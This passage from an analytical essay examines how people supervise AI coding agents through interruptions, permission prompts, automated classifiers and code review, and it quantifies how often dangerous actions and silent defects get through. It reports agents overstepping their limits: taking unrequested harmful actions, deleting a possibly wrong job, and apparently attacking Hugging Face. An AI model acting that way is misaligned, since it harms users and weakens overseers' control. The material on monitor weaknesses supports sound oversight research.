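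Anthropic's figures could mean that experienced users catch more faulty turns than new users, or only that they stop more sound ones, because the interruption rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose 12 turns in every 100 go wrong, and a new user interrupts five turns, including three of the faulty ones. Her detection rate is 25 per cent. An experienced user interrupts nine turns. If eight of them are faulty, his detection rate is 67 per cent and his monitoring is much better than hers. If only three are faulty, he catches no more than she does and stops six sound turns unnecessarily.

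To decide between better-targeted monitoring and disengagement, an independent reviewer would have to go through a sample of turns and mark where each went wrong, if it did. If users are targeting their monitoring better, they should catch a larger share of faulty turns as they gain experience, and catch them sooner after the first wrong step. If they are disengaging, they should miss more or take longer. The comparison should follow the same people over time on tasks of similar length and difficulty. It would also help to record whether the trace was on the screen, because a run with no interruptions could mean that the user watched and found no errors or that the user was away.

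Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better results, but the agent was improving over the same period, and the figures don't show what the staff missed. For now, the increase in interruptions among experienced users is a good reason to doubt that they stop supervising altogether, but weak evidence that they catch more of what goes wrong.

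### The cost of taking over

To take over from an agent, a person has to notice the problem, work out the current state of the task, and then act. Suppose the shop's agent sends refunds directly and starts using the wrong exchange rate six minutes into a run. The programmer notices at minute 14 and needs another five minutes to find out what has happened. If she lets the agent run while she investigates, it will send wrong refunds for 13 minutes. Pausing it as soon as she notices would reduce that to eight, though she would still need five minutes to investigate.

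Noticing can take far longer than that. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents the company was running probably carried out an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

An agent can shorten the delay by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the shop's agent had stopped to offer a choice between the two exchange rates, the programmer could have prevented the error. But an agent has no reason to ask about a choice it doesn't recognise as doubtful, and Anthropic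 acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Programmers need time to rebuild the task state, as did Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in before their shifts. Developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues forgot specific agreements with their agents after several days away from a project. The agents lost information too, because the software discards earlier parts of a long conversation to save space. To deal with this, five developers started new sessions by explaining the project again or having the agent write a handoff document. One complained that these documents include everything, so the reader has to find what matters.

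A programmer who takes over therefore has to check both what the agent has done and how much of the earlier conversation it can still access. If the programmer and the agent agreed on Monday to use the purchase-day rate for refunds, but the agent no longer has that part of the conversation, telling it on Thursday to "carry on as agreed" will produce the wrong refunds.

She then has to decide whether to redirect the agent or start again. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that an agent corrected halfway through did not get back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and restart. Restarting can make sense even when most of the work was good. If the agent can redo the job in 20 minutes while the programmer does something else, and she would need 15 minutes to understand the half-finished version, restarting takes less of her attention.

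If she restarts the agent, she still has to understand what went wrong so that she knows what to change in the prompt. The new run may also fail in a different way. And if the agent has already sent refunds, she must find out which ones before she runs it again, or it will refund some customers twice.

### How many agents one person can run

The time it takes to rebuild the task state matters more when one person supervises several agents. Researchers who study the supervision of robots use a simple formula to estimate how many a person can handle, which they call fan-out:

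agents = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work acceptably without its supervisor, and attention time is how long she must then spend on it. If each agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, she can attend to four others while one works, so she can run five in all. If she also needs five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, attention time rises to ten minutes and she can run only three.

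By a rough calculation from Chen and colleagues' averages, the agent worked for about 15.4 of the 27.9 minutes and the participant for 12.5 when real users solved their problem with the agent.

| Case | Unattended time | Attention time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| With 5 minutes to rebuild context | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
| The same, but the agent goes wrong after 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 |
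| Chen and colleagues' participants | 15.4 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could work on other tasks or supervise other agents while an agent is working. Their participants had only one problem to think about and no practice with agents. Practice might reduce the time developers spend attending to each agent, but switching between problems would increase it, so two agents is only a starting estimate.

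The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the agents need attention at convenient intervals and that the person does nothing else all day. If two agents stop at the same moment, one has to wait. Rebuilding context also probably takes longer with more agents, because she has been away from each one for longer and has thought about more unrelated work in between.

How long an agent can be left unattended is hard to estimate when its mistakes show no visible signs. An agent may run for 20 minutes without reporting a problem but make its first serious mistake after ten. The programmer will think she can supervise three such agents when she can supervise only two, and she will see nothing during the runs to show that her estimate is wrong.

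Splitting a job into small pieces makes each piece easier to understand, but it also limits how many agents a programmer can run, because each agent needs attention again sooner. If a piece takes the agent five minutes and needs three minutes of attention, the formula gives about 2.7, so the programmer can keep up with two agents but not quite three. The median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds would leave no time for a second agent, even if each turn needed only a minute of attention. Running many agents makes sense mainly for long turns, and in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

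People also have a reason to skip rebuilding the context, because it reduces how much work they can handle. With five agents and five minutes for each, the programmer handles 12 finished stretches of work an hour. If she spends another five minutes rebuilding the context each time, she handles only six. If she still keeps all five agents, each sits idle for 20 minutes in every round, waiting for her. She can get back to 12 an hour by accepting work without finding out what state it is in, and a manager who counts finished tasks will think she has doubled her output.

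## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Step-by-step approval lets the programmer prevent harm instead of repairing it, but she often has to judge each command in a few seconds and in the middle of other work.

### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt appears when an agent tries to do something its settings don't already allow. The software holds the action, displays it, and typically lets the user allow it once, allow that kind of action from now on, or refuse. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop.

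Products differ in how often they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended towards two extremes. Some asked users for frequent decisions, while others used automated review that users could hardly inspect or control.

Suppose the shop's agent asks to run a script called update_refunds.py. To judge the request, the programmer needs to know what the script contains, whether it will change the real database or a copy, whether she could undo the result, and whether the task calls for it, but the prompt shows her only the file name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).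 Prompts showed the command instead of its effect on files, so a request to run a set-up script looked routine whatever the script did.

The programmer does know what she asked for, which matters because many dangerous commands look normal on their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In most of the dangerous actions Anthropic examined that its automated checker had let through, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. She can correct that mistake if she reads the approval prompt closely enough to see, for example, which job it names.

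*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the request is only a notification and gives the user no control.

### How carefully people say they read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

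Most respondents adjust their attention to the risk. About 77 per cent check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the prompt shows the risk. It fails for update_refunds.py, because the name doesn't show that the script will overwrite records. In one case, an agent did something other than what the interviewee expected when approving the action.

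### Why an approval rate proves little

By March 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent and took it as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but an approval rate can't establish it, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval.

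The hypothetical reviewers below each see 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous request | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses the dangerous request and 29 safe ones | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 safe requests and approves the dangerous one | 97% | 0% |

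The last two reviewers both have the approval rate that Anthropic reported, but one catches every bad action and the other catches none. The perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than either, which makes them look more careless.

An approval rate sets an upper limit on detection if dangerous requests are common. Let *A* be the approval rate and *p* the share of requests that are dangerous. Even if reviewers refused only dangerous requests, they could catch at most (1 − *A*)/*p* of them. With 97 per cent approval and one request in ten dangerous, that is 30 per cent. If fewer than 3 per cent of requests are dangerous at that approval rate, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so the approval rate doesn't limit detection.

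The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests. The mix of people who answer prompts may also have changed, since experienced users turn on automatic approval more often.

### A planted dangerous command

Measuring a detection rate requires showing people requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

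The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table can be calculated from that.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
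|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that developers behave the same way at work. Anthropic doesn't report how much the testers earned, or whether they lost time or money by refusing a command. A tester who can do no lasting damage in a disposable environment may approve a command that she would refuse on her employer's servers. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

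Other features of the test should have made detection easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the actions in Anthropic's incident log often looked like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted.

The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands that each reviewer blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain this classifier's score, because in Anthropic's earlier evaluation it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. In the same evaluation, it missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though that percentage is rough because the sample is small.

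Anthropic published the August results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. It says the mode lets Claude work alone for longer. The company had an interest in the outcome, and it decided what to test and publish. In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests won't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

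Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

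### Does repetition wear people down?

About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing. If it didn't, testers who click quickly may have been more likely to see the command late, and part of the drop would then reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

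Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They may have picked up the habit of clicking through in earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Shorter sessions would do little about any of these problems.

If the number of prompts does cause the drop, asking less often could make people safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this, treating a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that too many requests can exhaust. Suppose the programmer sees every one of 100 dangerous actions and stops 5 per cent of them, or five. If a filter lets 25 of them run unseen, and having fewer prompts keeps her alert enough to stop 17 per cent of the remaining 75, she stops about 13.

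People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Thirty-four people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled their email, calendar and travel. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. Overall they approved about 73 per cent of requests, whereas a perfect reviewer would have approved 61 per cent.

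Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake either, so low stakes alone probably don't explain the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for unauthorised actions, and each described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient involved. Any of these differences could have helped participants, as could the type of action, since an unrequested purchase is easier to understand than a destructive command. Whether people refused depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

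Another 44 participants worked with a model that automatically approved eight of the required actions and left them ten decisions, including all seven unauthorised actions. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the unauthorised actions, no better than people who saw every request. Removing routine prompts didn't make people more discerning, although the sessions, at about 11 minutes, may have been too short for the extra prompts to tire anyone.

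A third group, of 35 participants, set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant then asked about unauthorised actions, they approved 133 of 199. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. These participants still reported high control over the assistant.

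### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic treats this as evidence that they scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because a plan describes the work in terms closer to the user's own request and usually arrives before she has turned to something else. A plan is also easy to change, because no work has started.

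The same gap could arise even if users examined plans and commands equally closely, because a plan contains many more decisions than a command. If a user objects to 3 per cent of decisions, and a plan contains 16 independent ones, she will object to at least one decision in about 39 per cent of plans (1 − 0.97 to the sixteenth power). The figure of 16 is made up to illustrate how much grouping decisions together could, by itself, raise the rejection rate.

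A rejected plan may also mean something different from a refused command. In Claude Code, users who don't approve a plan can keep planning and send feedback for another round, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Someone might do this to get a different file name or an extra test, without having seen any danger. People who ask for a plan may also have larger tasks or be more careful than people who don't.

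An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some programmers a plan and others a command, both with the same error of converting refunds at the refund-day rate. If the plan and the command stated the date equally plainly and programmers still caught the error more often in the plan, that would be evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely.

Even close scrutiny of a plan can't prevent every failure, because agents often depart from their plans. The research institute Data & Society (2026) distinguishes failures in turning a goal into a plan from failures in carrying out the plan, and approving a plan can prevent only the first kind.

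### Fewer problems or better corrections

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies for supervising computer-use agents, which operate websites and programs through the screen as a person would. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The 48 participants supervised agents in a live web environment.

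The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants did not get correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

Reducing the number of problems is still valuable. Suppose that agents take 20 problematic actions per 100 tasks and people correct 30 per cent of them, leaving 14. If a plan-based strategy halves the number of problematic actions and people correct the same share, seven remain. The harm falls by half, but people are no better at correcting the problems that still occur, which matters most when a single one could be disastrous. The experiment had only 48 participants, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in how often people corrected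 problems.

Interviews and comments from the study suggest that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having the power to stop the agent wasn't enough.

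## Why reviewers miss errors in finished work

Programmers can leave many errors in an agent's finished work, even though reviewing it should be the easiest way to supervise the agent, since they can take their time over the whole result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which programmers corrected only 28 of 71 silent defects. The researchers recorded what participants did before handing over the code, so they could trace where each review went wrong.

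### Where the reviews went wrong

The 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and reopen the list of requirements. They could submit the code only after it passed automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

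In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In the remaining third, it had a blatant defect: it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did three new tasks with the conditions in the same order. One of the 72 silent-defect tasks produced no usable result, which left 71.

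| Stage of the review | Cases that reached it | Where the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks |
| A check relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| A successful correction | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

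Participants corrected two more defects without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading the code, which brings the total to 28.

Reviews failed most often when people chose what to check. Only 40 of the 65 cases with extra checking (62 per cent) included a relevant check, whereas 86 to 88 per cent of cases got through each later stage. Of the 43 defects that participants failed to correct, 29 were in code that had received no relevant check. Few participants skipped extra checking, so a simple reminder to check would not have addressed the main problem. Some may still have checked half-heartedly, since one said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

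### A test that passes either way

One of the six tasks was a billing function that should add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. The made-up amounts below show which tests would reveal the defect.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
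| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first test is generic and shows only that the function runs and adds up charges, however many times it is repeated. The second checks cancellations, which the requirements treat specially, but the agent handled them correctly. Only the third gives a wrong total. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for, so the agent had to come up with the refund case itself.

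A reviewer also has to know the right answer. Someone who runs the third test and sees a total of $50 may find it plausible unless she has already worked out that it should be zero. This may be how some participants produced evidence of a defect without recognising it.

This was the easiest of the six defects, and participants corrected it in nine of 12 cases. The requirements mention refunds, so a reviewer can find the right test by checking each requirement in turn. In the hardest task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes when one began as the previous one ended. Only one of 12 participants corrected that. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The online shop's refund date might be even harder, because it wasn't among the programmer's requirements.

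### Confidence, feedback and visible failures

Participants usually didn't realise they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't correct it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected the defect.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they corrected the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But they gave the ratings afterwards, when anyone who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough, and the longer time includes repairing the code. Neither difference shows that participants who missed the defect would have found it if they had spent longer.

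Detection rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, although the share of cases in which participants did extra checking barely changed (about 92 per cent, then 91). Their checks were relevant in 63 per cent of cases in the second round, up from 50 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance. They also got better at interpreting what they found, recognising the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had revealing evidence, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

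Before the second round, participants learned which of their solutions were wrong, and one said this made them suspect a trap. This feedback is a likely reason for the improvement, but practice may also have helped, and the experiment had no group without feedback.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50 per cent) when it came immediately after a blatant one, but in one of 11 (9 per cent) when they did a task with correct code in between. This resembles the older complacency experiments, in which people became less watchful while automation worked steadily.

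The 9 per cent figure comes from only six people, and two more corrections would have raised it to 27 per cent. It is also lower than expected. Participants corrected about four in ten silent defects when the silent defect came before the blatant one. If a visible failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about that level. Either a single success made these six people less careful than they would otherwise have been, or something else about them or their tasks was different. For example, the silent defect was always their last task of the round. The difference between the two groups remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people the result is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

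The study also has no condition in which participants wrote the code themselves, so it does not measure the out-of-the-loop effect. A programmer who wrote the timetable function could easily have made the same mistake about back-to-back classes, and might have missed it when she reread her code. An experimenter could test whether delegation makes people worse at catching defects by having some participants write each function, others review an agent's version, and others review a colleague's, and then counting the defects that remain.

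### Judging a single line

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have very little to read. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, lines of code meant to check a function's result and raise an error if it is wrong. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and an assertion. About half of the assertions were wrong. Participants correctly judged 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about four out of five whether they were right or wrong.

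One function takes two lists and returns the items they have in common, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion does not remove repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92 per cent accepted the correct assertion for the same function. As with the billing code, most examples would not expose the error, so a reviewer has to think of a list with a repeated item.

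Kaufman and colleagues then watched ten other programmers judge assertions while thinking aloud. The programmers tended to do better when they could match each part of the assertion with a part of the description. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. If people look for counterexamples mainly after they become suspicious, they will often miss errors in assertions that look right, because they won't look for an example that breaks them.

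Participants who saw a comment explaining the assertion were no more accurate than those who saw none, even when the comment was exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5) and less accurate than exact comments did. An agent's summary of its work also usually leaves things out, so it may reassure reviewers without helping them find errors.

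The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Their age matters less than usual because the experiment tested people, though newer models may make subtler mistakes. The experiment included no human-written assertions, so it does not show that people judge AI's work less accurately than a colleague's.

### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer who rejects only half of the wrong assertions may be unable to tell them from correct ones, or she may have doubts but hesitate to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they think they see evidence of one.

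In this theory, every piece of work gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for faulty work, but some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. She objects when the impression passes a threshold. Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty work she objects to, which is the same as her detection rate. Her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound work she objects to. Two formulas then separate her ability from her willingness to object:

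d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent and about 1 for 84 per cent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d' is the distance between the average impressions that sound and faulty work make, and that someone with a d' of 0 cannot tell them apart. The value of c shows where the reviewer sets her threshold. It is 0 halfway between the two averages and rises as she becomes more reluctant to object. Both formulas assume that impressions vary equally for sound and faulty work.

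| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (hypothetical) | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lenient (hypothetical) | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Kaufman and colleagues' participants | 49.0% | 26.1% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The lenient reviewer misses half of all errors and the strict one misses a fifth, but they are almost equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. The lenient reviewer would catch more errors if objecting caused her less trouble, for example if raising a doubt didn't delay a colleague's release. A course in reading code would not address her problem.

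The programmers in the experiment caught about the same share of errors as the lenient reviewer, but they also rejected a quarter of the correct assertions, so they were worse at telling correct assertions from wrong ones. With the same ability and a threshold at the midpoint, they would catch about 62 per cent of the wrong assertions but reject 38 per cent of the correct ones. Telling them to be stricter would therefore help much less than giving them a better way to test an assertion. These estimates are rough because they combine people of different ability and assertions of different difficulty.

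The same calculation isn't possible for *Looks Fine to Me*, because Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants objected to correct code. Signal detection also fits their experiment less well, since participants had to create some of the evidence by choosing what to test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether clues to a problem are available from whether a person notices them. In 34 of the 43 uncorrected cases in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants never ran a test that would have revealed the defect. They could have found it by reading the code, but a lower threshold for objecting would not have helped someone who looked only at test results.

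### The effect of rare errors

As the work a strict reviewer checks improves, more of her objections are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the strict reviewer in the table catches 160 of them and objects to 80 sound ones, so two-thirds of her objections are right. If only 20 are faulty, she catches 16 and objects to 98 sound ones, so about six in seven of her objections are wrong, and her colleagues may start to ignore them. The lenient reviewer would catch only 10 of the 20, but about a third of her objections would be right.

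It therefore makes sense to object less readily when errors are rare. Suppose that a share *p* of changes is faulty and that missing an error costs *k* times as much as objecting to a sound change. The threshold that keeps the total cost lowest is:

c = ln((1 − *p*)/(*pk*))/d'

The table below shows the result for a reviewer with a d' of 2.1 if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless objection.

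| Faulty changes | Best c | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.77 | 97% | 6.9 |
| 2% | 0.43 | 73% | 5.3 |
| 0.2% | 1.53 | 31% | 1.4 |

The reviewer's detection rate falls from 97 to 31 per cent as the agent improves, even though her ability is the same in every row and she makes the best possible decisions. She misses fewer errors in total, but when the agent makes a hundredth as many errors, the number she misses falls only to about a fifth.

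A low detection rate isn't always a sign of carelessness, because a reviewer may set a high threshold for objecting in order to avoid needless objections. But if a missed error would do far more harm than 20 needless objections, the best threshold is lower and she should catch more. She also has to know how common errors are, which is hard when defects have no visible effects. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty and she thinks only 0.2 per cent are, she will set her threshold too high and catch 31 per cent of the faulty changes instead of 73 per cent.

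This is also a reason to be careful about applying detection rates from experiments to ordinary work. About half of the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect. If errors are rarer at work and reviewers raise their threshold for flagging one, they will catch a smaller share than in the experiments. Neither study varied how common errors were, so neither shows how much people adjust.

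### Twice the output without more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did not find that more went wrong at a mid-sized software company that doubled its output with AI. An increase would be expected if reviewers miss so much. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted into the codebase) within a year. The study analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

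Total volume tripled because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Reviewers seem to have written about as many detailed reviews as before, while most of the extra work went through with a silent approval or no human review at all. Applying those percentages to each developer's monthly output gives about eight pull requests with a written comment before the increase and nine after it. The number without one rose from about 13 to 35. Reviewers can read carefully and approve without commenting, so these numbers show a decline in the share of work that was visibly reviewed, but not necessarily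 in attention.

Despite this, the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers opened slightly more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other pull requests, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin.

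These results suggest that quality does not collapse as soon as people review less. If written comments had been stopping many serious defects, halving the share of pull requests that received them should have led to more reverts. Human review may have caught fewer serious defects than managers tend to assume, or AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people would otherwise have caught. Reviewers may also have saved their comments for the changes that most needed them.

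Studies of other projects also differ on how much people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Projects that do skip review skip it for 69 per cent of agents' test changes but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they take risk into account. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than people's, although those from all five merged faster.

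*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests written without AI, and the rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI's work. The rate fell below 30 per cent for a group the study calls "fleet operators", but people reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests even in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. All these studies measure whether a review took place, how long merging took or how many comments people wrote, not how many errors reviewers caught.

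Reverts are also an incomplete measure of errors. A change gets reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If customers complain about the shop's refunds after three months, a developer will probably correct the exchange rate in a new pull request, because undoing the original change would bring back the old problem with currencies. The company's records would then contain a bug fix but no revert, and if nobody complained, they would contain neither.

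At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They checked for follow-up fixes only 7 and 14 days ahead, and counted only those by the same developer in the same repository. The merge rate, like the approval rate for an agent's commands, is even weaker evidence of quality. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

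If the share of faulty changes stays the same, doubling output doubles the number of faults. If 2 per cent of merged changes contain a silent defect, a team of 50 developers who each merge 20 changes a month adds 20 defects a month to its code. At 40 changes each, the team adds 40 defects a month, though its revert rate could be the same.

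## How supervisors lose or never gain the skill to check

More code requires more reviewers who can recognise faults, but working with AI may leave fewer people with that skill. Some never learn it because AI did the work they would have learned from. Others learn it but lose it through disuse. A reviewer may also have the skill but not use it, as in automation complacency. Identifying each problem requires a different kind of study.

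| Problem | Study that could show it | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| She never learned | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it | Those who learned with AI do worse |
| She lost the skill | Test experts, have only some of them work with AI for months, then test everyone without it | AI users decline more than the others |
| She has the skill but doesn't use it | Test people without AI, paying some of them for each error they find | Payment helps AI users much more than it helps others |

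### Learning a new library with AI

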